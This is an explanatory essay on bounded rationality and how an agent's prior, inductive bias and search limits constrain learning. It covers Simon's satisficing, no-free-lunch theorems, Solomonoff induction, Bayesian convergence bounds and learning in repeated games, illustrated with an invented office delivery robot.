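# Bounded Rationality and Imported Priors: How an Agent's Starting Model Limits What It Can Learn

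## Bounded agents, their starting models and four ways these limit learning

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a wasp, a robot or even a thermostat. Before its first observation, every agent already has assumptions about the world that came from evolution, a designer or earlier training. These assumptions are its imported prior. An agent also has limited time, memory and computing power, and has only the information that reaches it. Bounded rationality is reasoning and choosing well within such limits.

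Both facts affect how much an agent can learn. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig write that after sufficient experience, the behaviour of a rational agent "can become effectively independent of its prior knowledge". This is true only for some agents in some worlds, under conditions that theorems spell out. Two insect examples a few lines earlier in the same chapter already suggest that it is not true of agents in general.

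An invented example helps to distinguish the possibilities. A delivery robot carries parcels around an office building. A shortcut through one door would save it five minutes a trip, and the door is unlocked all day, but the robot has taken the long way round every day for years. The change needed for it to take the shortcut depends on why it doesn't take it now.

### What counts as rational for a limited agent

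Economists long worked with a demanding idea of the rational agent, which Simon (1978) sets out in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. The agent must know every option open to it, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how it will value those consequences now and later, and be able to compare them all on a single scale.

Real agents fall short of this by an enormous margin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Resource Bounded Agents*, reports an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Someone with just 140 logically independent beliefs, who wants to be sure that they do not contradict one another, has about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations to check, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years for the job. (The encyclopedia writes "pairs", which must be a slip: 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs, and the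 large figure is 2^140.)

Herbert Simon dropped the assumption that agents maximize. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes someone selling a house who has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that meets this price. Simon later called this satisficing. The threshold, which he called an aspiration level, goes up when good offers come easily and down when they don't. A seller could in principle calculate the best threshold, but only with nearly complete knowledge of how probable each offer is on every later day, which ordinary sellers lack.

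In chess, looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one can greatly reduce the search. Simon roughly estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, can be played in about 10^24 legal ways. With this approach, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. He tried it on only two positions, but the gap is about 22 orders of magnitude, so the reduction would be large even if his estimate were far off.

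Sometimes it would be foolish for an agent to do the full calculation, even though it could. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in 1967, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bounded Rationality*. In his example, a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory of rational choice, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

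I. J. Good, another statistician, kept the goal of maximizing but took the time and effort of thinking into account. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), quote his 1971 definition of "type II" rationality: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". (Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.) A type II robot keeps planning its route as long as another second of planning can be expected to save more than a second of driving, then sets off. But working out when to stop also takes time and, as Russell and Subramanian point out, is often harder than the original problem. Simon made much the same objection to the economist George Stigler's 1961 model, in which a searcher balances the cost of further search against its return. The searcher would have to estimate both,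 in a situation already too complex for full calculation.

Russell and Subramanian get round this by asking a different question. They leave aside what the agent should do, or think about, at each moment, and ask which program its designer should install. A bounded-optimal program is the best one that the given machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(l, M, E)$$

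Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $V(l, M, E)$ is the value of what happens when $M$ runs program $l$ in environment $E$, and $p(E)$ is the probability the designer assigns to that environment. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a finite number, so at least one of them must do best. A perfectly rational program may not exist, because there may be no program that can compute the perfect action in time.

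In one of their toy cases, three decision procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their decisions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. An agent that runs only the 7-second procedure averages 0.21, because seven times out of ten the deadline comes before it has an answer. An agent that runs all three in turn, quickest first, averages 0.25, even though the 7-second procedure never finishes.

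Simon's agent stops at an option that is good enough, Good's agent weighs up each further bit of thought, and a bounded-optimal agent may do neither. It runs the program that a very capable designer would have picked. The $p(E)$ in the formula is the designer's prior, not the agent's. The program is the best one for the mix of environments that the designer expected, and it need not contain any probabilities. If the designer expected buildings full of locked doors, the best program may well have no step for trying handles.

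### Priors, world models and Bayes' rule

The robot's world model is whatever part of it predicts what will happen, including the results of its own actions. Here the model consists of a map, some travel times and a guess about each lock. A hypothesis is one complete way the building might be, according to the model, and the hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses. A prior gives each hypothesis a probability before the robot receives the evidence in question. The robot's policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. An agent can also have a prior over actions. For example, a robot might start out trying a door handle on one pass in a thousand, whatever it believes about locks.

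Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. For a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(e \mid h)$ is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and $P(e)$ is the average of that probability over every hypothesis in the space, weighted by the priors.

Suppose the door has a lamp that shows green when it is unlocked, and the robot's camera reads the lamp badly. It reports green 80% of the time if the door is unlocked and 20% of the time if it is locked. The robot starts out giving a 10% probability to "unlocked". After one report of green, that becomes

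$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

If the camera's errors are independent, a second green raises the probability to 0.64 and a third to 0.88. Each green multiplies the odds by four, whatever they were before.

### Where a starting model comes from

Philosophers and statisticians have written far more about how to use a prior than about how an agent acquires one. Suppes (2007), in *Where do Bayesian priors come from?*, complained that there was almost no detailed discussion of how past experience forms priors. There are three places to look for the origin of an imported prior.

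Evolution is the oldest source of starting models. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest. They also describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again. In their telling, it will repeat this dozens of times. The wasp gets plenty of experience but has no way to use it to change its plan.

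An agent's starting model can also come from its designer. The textbook section *Designing Agents* distinguishes the knowledge in an agent from the knowledge in its designer's head. Its extreme example is the thermostat, a device that may take a great deal of design work and does well in its niche but is helpless outside it. Russell and Norvig would say that such a device lacks autonomy, meaning that it relies on what its designer knew rather than on what it perceives. But they don't recommend complete autonomy from the start, because an agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random.

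Earlier training also limits what an agent learns. Simon describes a study he did with a colleague, Dearborn, of what businessmen saw as a company's main problem after reading a case description. Sales and accounting executives found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organization. Their careers had mostly determined what they saw in the same description. A language model has a similar training history. Before anyone starts rewarding it for correct answers, it has learned from a huge body of text which continuations are likely, and those probabilities are its starting policy.

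### Four reasons why the robot goes the long way

*The robot thinks the door is probably locked.* The calculation above covers this case, and Russell and Norvig are right about it. Even if the robot starts with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the door is unlocked, five green readings in a row raise it to just over one half. A red reading cancels a green one, but if the door is unlocked, four readings in five will be green, so the robot will eventually learn that it is. The low starting probability delays this, which can matter when the robot has little time. If it passes the lamp only twice before its owners move it to another building, its starting belief has in effect decided the question.

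*The robot's map cannot represent a door there.* The map stores that stretch of wall as an unbroken line, so every hypothesis the robot can form has a solid wall there. The camera then reports a green lamp on the wall. If the robot assigns a 1% probability to its camera being faulty, and expects a faulty camera to report a lamp on a blank wall one time in a thousand and a working camera one time in a million, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a faulty camera to about 91%. The robot has reasoned correctly, but because it cannot consider a door, it treats evidence of one as evidence of a faulty camera. Further sightings will make it more certain of the fault. Statisticians call a model like this misspecified, because its hypothesis space does not include the true process.

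The same thing happens if the map can represent the door but the prior gives it a probability of exactly zero, because zero times anything is zero. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses that start with more than zero, which are called the prior's support. Simon noticed in 1955 that the classical theory of choice has no room for "unanticipated consequences", and Bayesian updating has the same gap in how it handles beliefs. Someone or something has to change the model itself to close that gap.

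*The robot never tries the door because it expects it to be locked.* The map is now correct and the prior that the door is unlocked is back at 10%, but this door has no lamp, so the robot can only find out by pushing it. A successful push saves five minutes and a failed one loses a minute. The expected gain from trying on any one trip is therefore 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 minutes, and a robot that considers only the current parcel drives past. More years of driving the corridor don't change this, because they give the robot no evidence about the door and its estimate stays at 10%.

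A less short-sighted robot would try the handle at lower priors, but it could still keep a false belief. Russell and Norvig count information gathering as part of rationality, as when a sensible agent looks before it crosses the road. Over a hundred trips with an unchanging lock, one push has an expected gain of 0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 1, or about 49 minutes, so a robot that counted all the trips would try the handle at once. But if its prior for "unlocked" is below 1 in 501, the expected gain is negative even over a hundred trips. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, which five glances at a lamp could overturn, the robot would never push the handle and so would never correct its false belief.

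*The shortcut is on the map, but the search stops before finding it.* This robot believes, correctly, that the door is unlocked. It has twelve deliveries to plan, which it can order in 479,001,600 ways. It satisfices, meaning that it examines plans one at a time and accepts the first that takes under forty minutes. It finds a 38-minute plan along the main corridors and sets off. A 31-minute plan that uses the shortcut was further down the list. More evidence about the door would not help, because the robot's belief about it is already correct. More planning time, a stricter standard or a different search order would help. Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict the order in which a chess player examines moves. A robot's search order comes from whoever wrote its planner, so it is also part of what the agent imports.

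The four robots behave identically, but a repair that works for one may not help another. A better camera helps the robot with the low prior but not the one whose model treats the wall as solid. A faster processor doesn't help the robot that won't push the door unless it uses the extra capacity to take future trips into account.

The repairs can also work against each other. In Simon's 1955 paper, the choosing organism deliberately simplifies its model of the situation so that the model fits within its computing capacity. His Nobel lecture explains that a decision maker can find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and that neither approach is better in general. The robot can search all of a coarse map with few doors, but that map may leave out the shortcut. If the map is detailed enough to include the shortcut, the search may never reach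 it.

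## Why no learner can start without assumptions

Suppose the delivery robot has tried forty doors on the first four floors and found every one unlocked. It must now predict whether three doors on the fifth floor, where it has never been, are locked. Its record is equally consistent with the obvious guess that all three are unlocked, with the whole fifth floor being locked, and with only the middle door being locked.

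More tests on the lower floors won't help the robot choose between "every door is unlocked" and "only the fifth floor is locked". Both hypotheses gave the forty results a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the robot started out thinking the first hypothesis nine times as probable as the second, it will still think so however many doors it tests on those floors.

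Any finite set of data fits many hypotheses that disagree about cases outside it. The data cannot rank hypotheses that fit them equally well, so a learner that makes a prediction about a new case must be using something that is not in the data.

### From Hume to inductive bias

The argument comes from David Hume's problem of how to justify reasoning from past cases to new ones, known as the problem of induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) present it as a dilemma in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Logic alone can't justify such reasoning, because supposing that it will fail involves no contradiction. Its past success can't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue relies on the same kind of reasoning.

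Hume thought that all induction rests on one principle, that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that although every inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. The robot's guess about the fifth floor depends on an assumption about this building and its owners, while a weather forecast depends on a different one. Such assumptions are more modest and easier to examine than Hume's principle, but each still needs support, which will rest on further assumptions.

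Even someone who grants that the future resembles the past has to decide in what respect. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds anyone has seen are green, and all of them are also grue. A learner who extends the first pattern will expect the next emerald to be green, while one who extends the second will expect it to be blue. People who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a clause about observation to define "green", so the clause in our definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is the more artificial word.

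The computer scientist Tom Mitchell brought the point into machine learning in his 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization to another when both fit its data. A learner with no bias keeps every labeling of the doors that agrees with its record and predicts by majority vote. For any door it has not tried, exactly half of those labelings mark the door "unlocked" and half "locked", so the learner can report what it has seen but cannot predict anything else.

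### Three doors and eight possibilities

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed this idea into what are known as the no-free-lunch theorems. The three doors can illustrate how they work. Each door is unlocked (U) or locked (L), so there are eight possibilities. The table shows the number of correct predictions for a robot that extends the pattern and predicts UUU, and for one that predicts ULU instead.

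| Actual state | Correct if it predicts UUU | Correct if it predicts ULU |
|---|---|---|
| UUU | 3 | 2 |
| UUL | 2 | 1 |
| ULU | 2 | 3 |
| LUU | 2 | 1 |
| ULL | 1 | 2 |
| LUL | 1 | 0 |
| LLU | 1 | 2 |
| LLL | 0 | 1 |
| **Total out of 24** | **12** | **12** |

Both average 50%, and so does every other set of predictions, because each door is unlocked in four rows and locked in the other four. Seeing each answer before making the next prediction doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of someone who guesses on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 128 possible rules for guessing from the earlier mornings. Each rule makes no mistakes in one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

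Wolpert concluded from his results that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, testing each on data held back from training and keeping the one that performs best. On Wolpert's reading, keeping the one that performs worst would have just as much formal justification. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he still held that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

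The weak point is that the average gives the eight rows equal weight, which assumes that they are equally probable. This is a drastic assumption. If all labelings of the building's 43 doors are equally probable, then after forty unlocked doors the chance that the next is unlocked is still one half. Critics whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote call this a universe in which learning is impossible by definition, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly there.

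Many people working on machine learning reply that our universe is not like that. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks have biases that suit it. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) find it absurd to think that after a long run of black ravens, the next is as likely to be white as black. They are surely right about ravens, but their confidence comes from experience of this world, so it can't show that a learner could do without assumptions.

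Wolpert also offered the defence that if we average over all possible weightings of the rows, as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the equal weighting up a level, where it needs just as much justification. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on any average, which is that every rule that goes from data alone to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. For example, UUU fails completely in a building where LLL would have been perfect.

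They also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a list of candidate rules that the user supplies, and that the bias is in the list. Given enough examples, an algorithm that picks the candidate with the fewest errors comes close to the best one on the list, while an algorithm that picks the candidate with the most errors comes close to the worst. This is a good reason to prefer the first algorithm whatever the list, but it doesn't guarantee that the list contains anything useful.

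### The search for a neutral prior

A prior can be impartial in several ways, and the choice among them affects what an agent learns. If the robot treats all labelings as equally likely, it gives the forty-first door a 50% chance of being unlocked, as above, so it has learned nothing about that door from the first forty. If it treats all proportions of unlocked doors as equally likely, which is the assumption behind Laplace's rule of succession, seeing the first forty raises that chance from 50% to 41/42, or about 98%.

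Ray Solomonoff made the most ambitious attempt in 1964. Write the observations as a string of zeros and ones, and imagine a computer that runs a program made of random bits. The chance that coin tosses spell out a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior for a string $x$ adds up these chances over all the programs that make computer $U$ print something beginning with $x$:

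$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{\rho \in D_U(x)} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}$$

Here $D_U(x)$ contains each such program without superfluous bits at its end, and $\ell(\rho)$ is the length of program $\rho$. Short programs count for more, so the prior favours strings with a simple description. (Some programs stall, which makes the probabilities add up to slightly less than they should. There are ways to rescale them.)

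This prior is attractive because its predictions converge to the right ones, with probability 1, whenever a computable process generates the observations. This still assumes that the process is computable, though that assumption is very broad. Rathmanner and Hutter add that even when the process isn't computable, the prior does well if some computable predictor does.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth (2022) uses this to bring back Goodman's problem in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. In one language, "print zeros forever" might take 20 bits and "print ten zeros, then ones forever" might take 35. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data, but the all-zeros program has $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times the weight of the other. In a language with different basic operations, the lengths could be reversed, and an agent using it would be just as confident that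 the next digit is a one.

The standard reply appeals to the invariance theorem. Any of these languages can run programs written in any other, once someone supplies a translator. If the translator takes $c$ bits, no program grows by more than $c$ bits in translation, so the two priors satisfy

$$\lambda_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,\lambda_{U'}(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

A predictor's loss can be measured as $-\log_2 p$ bits whenever it gave probability $p$ to what actually happened, so a coin-toss guess loses one bit. By the inequality, an agent that uses $U$ has a total loss at most $c$ bits greater than that of an agent that uses $U'$, however long the sequence. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the extra loss over a million predictions averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. The same guarantee is useless for a robot that makes 300 predictions in its working life, because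 tossing a coin every time would lose only 300 bits.

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that, for any particular sequence, the choice of language can make the difference arbitrarily large. The guarantee holds for predictors but fails for agents that also act, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

### Putnam's diagonal argument

A second problem, which a longer sequence does not solve, is that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that nothing a computer can calculate would do the same job.

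No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence that defeats it, one digit at a time. If the predictor assigns a probability of one half or more to the next digit being 1, that digit is 0; otherwise, it is 1. The predictor never gives the true next digit a probability above one half, so it never does better than a coin flip. Yet the sequence is computable, because the predictor is, and a program that carries out this construction predicts every digit perfectly.

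The sequences that defeat a predictor can be simple. A predictor that always assigns a probability of one half fails on 0000…, as Neth notes. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of a one as the number of ones so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two. Its successive estimates are 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on, so Putnam's recipe produces 010101… The pattern is obvious, but Laplace's rule never predicts it because it uses only the counts of ones and digits, not their order.

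Neth's dilemma comes from combining the two problems. Critics object that Solomonoff's prior depends on a choice of language and that nobody can compute it. Its defenders reply that the differences between languages disappear with enough data, and that computers can approximate the prior. But any approximation an agent can use is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case nothing guarantees that they will ever agree, and shared evidence may even drive them towards complete disagreement. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would be a substantive assumption about the world, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

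A referee suggested to Neth that the agent's real prior is Solomonoff's and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. Neth agrees that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a physical agent can have a prior it can neither compute nor act on.

Rathmanner and Hutter, writing eleven years before Neth, defended the Solomonoff prior as a gold standard. They compared it to chess, where nobody can search the full tree of moves, yet programs that search part of it beat world champions. The comparison is of limited help because chess has one set of rules and one correct value for each position, while there are infinitely many Solomonoff priors. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method counts as an approximation to one of them, given a suitable choice of language and limits. The advice to "approximate Solomonoff" therefore gives a designer very little guidance on what to build.

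A third answer is to welcome the dependence on language. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff came to see subjectivity as a desirable and necessary feature, because an agent's earlier knowledge enters through the choice of machine. A forum post, *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction*, gives the example of a kitchen worker who has separate concepts for boning knives and filleting knives, and so can briefly describe some situations that others would need many words for. This seems the best of the three answers, but it gives up on neutrality, because the language is an imported prior.

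### What strong and weak assumptions cost

Weaker assumptions leave a learner with more candidates to choose from, so it needs more data to choose well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider the algorithm that picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the examples. Its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $\sqrt{\ln N / 2n}$, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $n$ the number of examples, all drawn independently from the same source. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, the gap is at most 6 percentage points. A million candidates raise that limit to 8 points, and cutting the examples to 100 while keeping the original 1,000 candidates raises it to 19. A shorter list of candidates lowers the limit, but even the best candidate on it may have a high error rate.

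Statisticians describe the same trade-off by splitting a prediction's average squared error into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y} - y)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}] - \mu)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y})}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

Let $y$ be the time the robot's next trip down a corridor will take, $\mu$ the true average time, and $\hat{y}$ the robot's prediction. Bias, in this narrower statistical sense, is how far the average prediction is from $\mu$. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the robot had seen different trips. Noise is the variation between trips, which no predictor can remove.

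Suppose trips average 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, and the designer wrongly believed that they average 50. The robot could use the mean of its own trips, which has no bias but a variance of $400/n$ after $n$ trips. It could use the designer's figure, which has no variance but a squared bias of 100. Or it could go halfway between them, for a squared bias of 25 and a variance of $100/n$. Leaving out the noise, which is 400 in every case, the errors are:

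| Trips seen | Own mean | Designer's figure | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| 100 | 4 | 100 | 26 |

After two trips, a robot that ignores its own experience and uses the designer's incorrect figure predicts better than one that relies on experience alone. The compromise between the two predicts better than the robot's own mean until the twelfth trip. But this depends on how wrong the designer was. If the designer's figure had been 20 seconds, the compromise would have had an error of 450 after two trips, more than double that of the robot's own mean.

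Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use this decomposition to defend people's rules of thumb. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using one such rule, take-the-best, checks clues such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, starting with the most reliable. They decide on the first clue that separates the two cities and ignore the rest. Multiple regression weighs all the clues together and usually fits the known cities better. But it has to estimate every weight from the data, and when there are few cities those estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. Take-the-best can then predict new cases more accurately, even though it uses less information and computation.

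This gives Herbert Simon's satisficing agents a better defence than saving time, because a simple rule may also be more accurate when data are scarce. Simple rules aren't better in general, though. Take-the-best has a strong inductive bias, since it never lets several weaker clues outweigh a better one. Regression should be more accurate where many clues matter about equally and data are plentiful. Gigerenzer and Brighton call a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment where it is used, so a rule can lose that status when the agent moves to a different environment.

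## When enough evidence outweighs the starting beliefs

A low prior is the easiest of the delivery robot's four possible problems for evidence to correct. The simplest case is an observer that updates by Bayes' rule and whose actions don't affect what it sees. An agent that chooses its own data can fail in other ways too.

### How quickly a low prior recovers

Suppose the camera that watches the door's lamp now reads it correctly only 65% of the time. A green report then multiplies the odds of "unlocked" by 65/35, or about 1.86, instead of four. If the door is unlocked, red reports will still cancel some of the green ones, so over a long run the odds will grow by a factor of about 1.2 per report.

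At that rate, a hypothesis that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches even odds after about 38 reports, one that starts at 1 in a million after about 76, and one that starts at 1 in a billion after about 114. Because evidence multiplies the odds, making the prior a thousand times smaller adds only about 38 reports. After 200 reports, robots that started at 1 in 2, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million will usually all be more than 99.99% sure, which statisticians describe as the prior washing out.

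If an agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. With a prior of one in a billion, enough evidence can still make the hypothesis probable, just as it can with a prior of one half.

### A limit on total error

The same reasoning works for any list of hypotheses. A Bayesian observer predicts with a weighted average of them, called a mixture:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:n})$$

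Here $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ observations, $\nu(x_{1:n})$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives them, and $w_\nu$ is that hypothesis's prior. Let $\mu$ be the true process. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for $\mu$:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x_{1:n}), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

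The logarithm on the left measures how much worse the mixture predicted the observations than the true process would have. Its average over the data that $\mu$ produces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. It is zero only if the two are the same. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. This gives the form of the bound in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*:

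$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t \,\|\, \xi_t)\big] \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\xi_t$ are the true and predicted probabilities for observation $t$, given everything before it.

The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the observer's total expected error stays below a fixed number however long it watches, and its predictions must converge to the true probabilities. A prior of 1 in 1,000 allows a total of 6.9, and 1 in a million allows 13.8. Giving a 50% probability to something that is certain to happen adds 0.69, so the limit for the 1-in-1,000 prior equals the error from about ten such predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter explain a simpler version for a true process that leaves nothing to chance, in which the probabilities the observer gave to things that then didn't happen add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$.

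The result also covers observers that have to act on their predictions, as long as their actions don't affect the data. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* compares a Bayesian observer of this kind with one that knows the true process. If the informed observer's total loss stays finite, so does the Bayesian's. If the informed observer's loss grows without limit, the ratio of the two losses approaches 1.

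Probabilities must add up to 1, so at most a thousand hypotheses can each have a prior of 1 in 1,000. If the robot treats all labelings of the building's 43 doors as equally likely, each has a weight of $2^{-43}$ and the bound is 29.8. That equals the total log loss from assigning a 50% chance to each door, so the bound still holds but doesn't guarantee that the robot will predict better than chance.

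### When opinions merge

The error bound applies to predictions of the next observation. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that an observer can also learn the right probabilities for claims about the entire future, such as "from now on, the door will be unlocked on more than half of all days". Their theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that whatever the observer gives probability zero really does have probability zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states this condition and the theorem's measure of disagreement, total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the observer's probability and the true probability for any event. Under this condition, the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1. Two people with different priors will therefore come to agree, provided that neither rules out anything the other thinks possible.

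Absolute continuity can fail even when an observer considers every finite record possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example that fits the robot's door. Suppose the door is unlocked on two thirds of days, at random, but the observer is certain that the figure is one third. The observer gives every finite record of days some positive probability, so nothing it sees will ever contradict its belief outright. But it gives probability zero to the door being unlocked on more than half of days in the long run, which is certain to happen. Because the observer is certain of its figure, it will keep predicting one third forever.

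*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for this kind of merging. Predicting only the next step requires a weaker condition. An observer that uses Laplace's rule gives probability zero to any exact frequency, including the true one, so its opinions about the infinite future never fully merge with the truth. Its total expected error no longer has a fixed bound, but over $n$ predictions it is still at most $\ln(n+1)$, which is 6.9 after a thousand predictions and 13.8 after a million. The average error per prediction therefore goes to zero, which is all the robot needs to plan tomorrow's route.

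### Players who must predict one another

Giving the truth a positive weight is harder when an agent must predict another agent that is also making predictions. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game, update by Bayes' rule and do whatever is best given their beliefs. If each player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are really using, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

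*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case in which each player's beliefs include the strategy the other actually uses. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever, but is unsure which round it is. The best reply to such a belief is a strategy of the same form, so it is among those the other player considers possible. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

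Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this trouble is widespread. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalized the result. Matching pennies illustrates the problem. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Anyone who can predict the opponent's rule can beat it, so each player wants a rule that the other's model gets wrong. This closely resembles Putnam's construction, with an opponent in place of the awkward sequence.

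The difficulty is smaller in some games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players only need to be able to learn each other's best play, not every strategy they consider possible. This can work in coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices.

Leike and colleagues looked for one large class of strategies that would work for every game. Their solution gives all the players access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the chance that this program outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The program may itself consult the oracle, so it could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, there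 is a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best replies to beliefs about that class.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they supply the missing construction. Their group includes two of the 2016 paper's three authors. They also explain why Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule out the construction. The theorem assumes, among other things, that every randomized strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that only makes moves the randomized one is reasonably likely to make. Their class contains randomized strategies with no such counterpart.

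This solution is mathematical rather than practical, because no computer can calculate the oracle's answers. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle down, but nobody watching it can tell how close the current guess is. All the players also have to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify that assumption. The result also depends on exact payoffs, since players of matching pennies will only randomize if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value for them. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if small random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero and the players almost never learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow such arbitrary changes to the payoffs. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't much help a designer whose robots have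 payoffs that nobody can specify exactly.

### Is the agent only sure of itself?

An observer who is certain that the door is unlocked on a third of days is also certain that its beliefs will match the truth in the long run. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride, the philosopher Gordon Belot criticizes this kind of confidence. He argues that convergence theorems embarrass Bayesians because they show that every Bayesian agent must give probability zero to its own long-run failure, even on problems where failure is typical.

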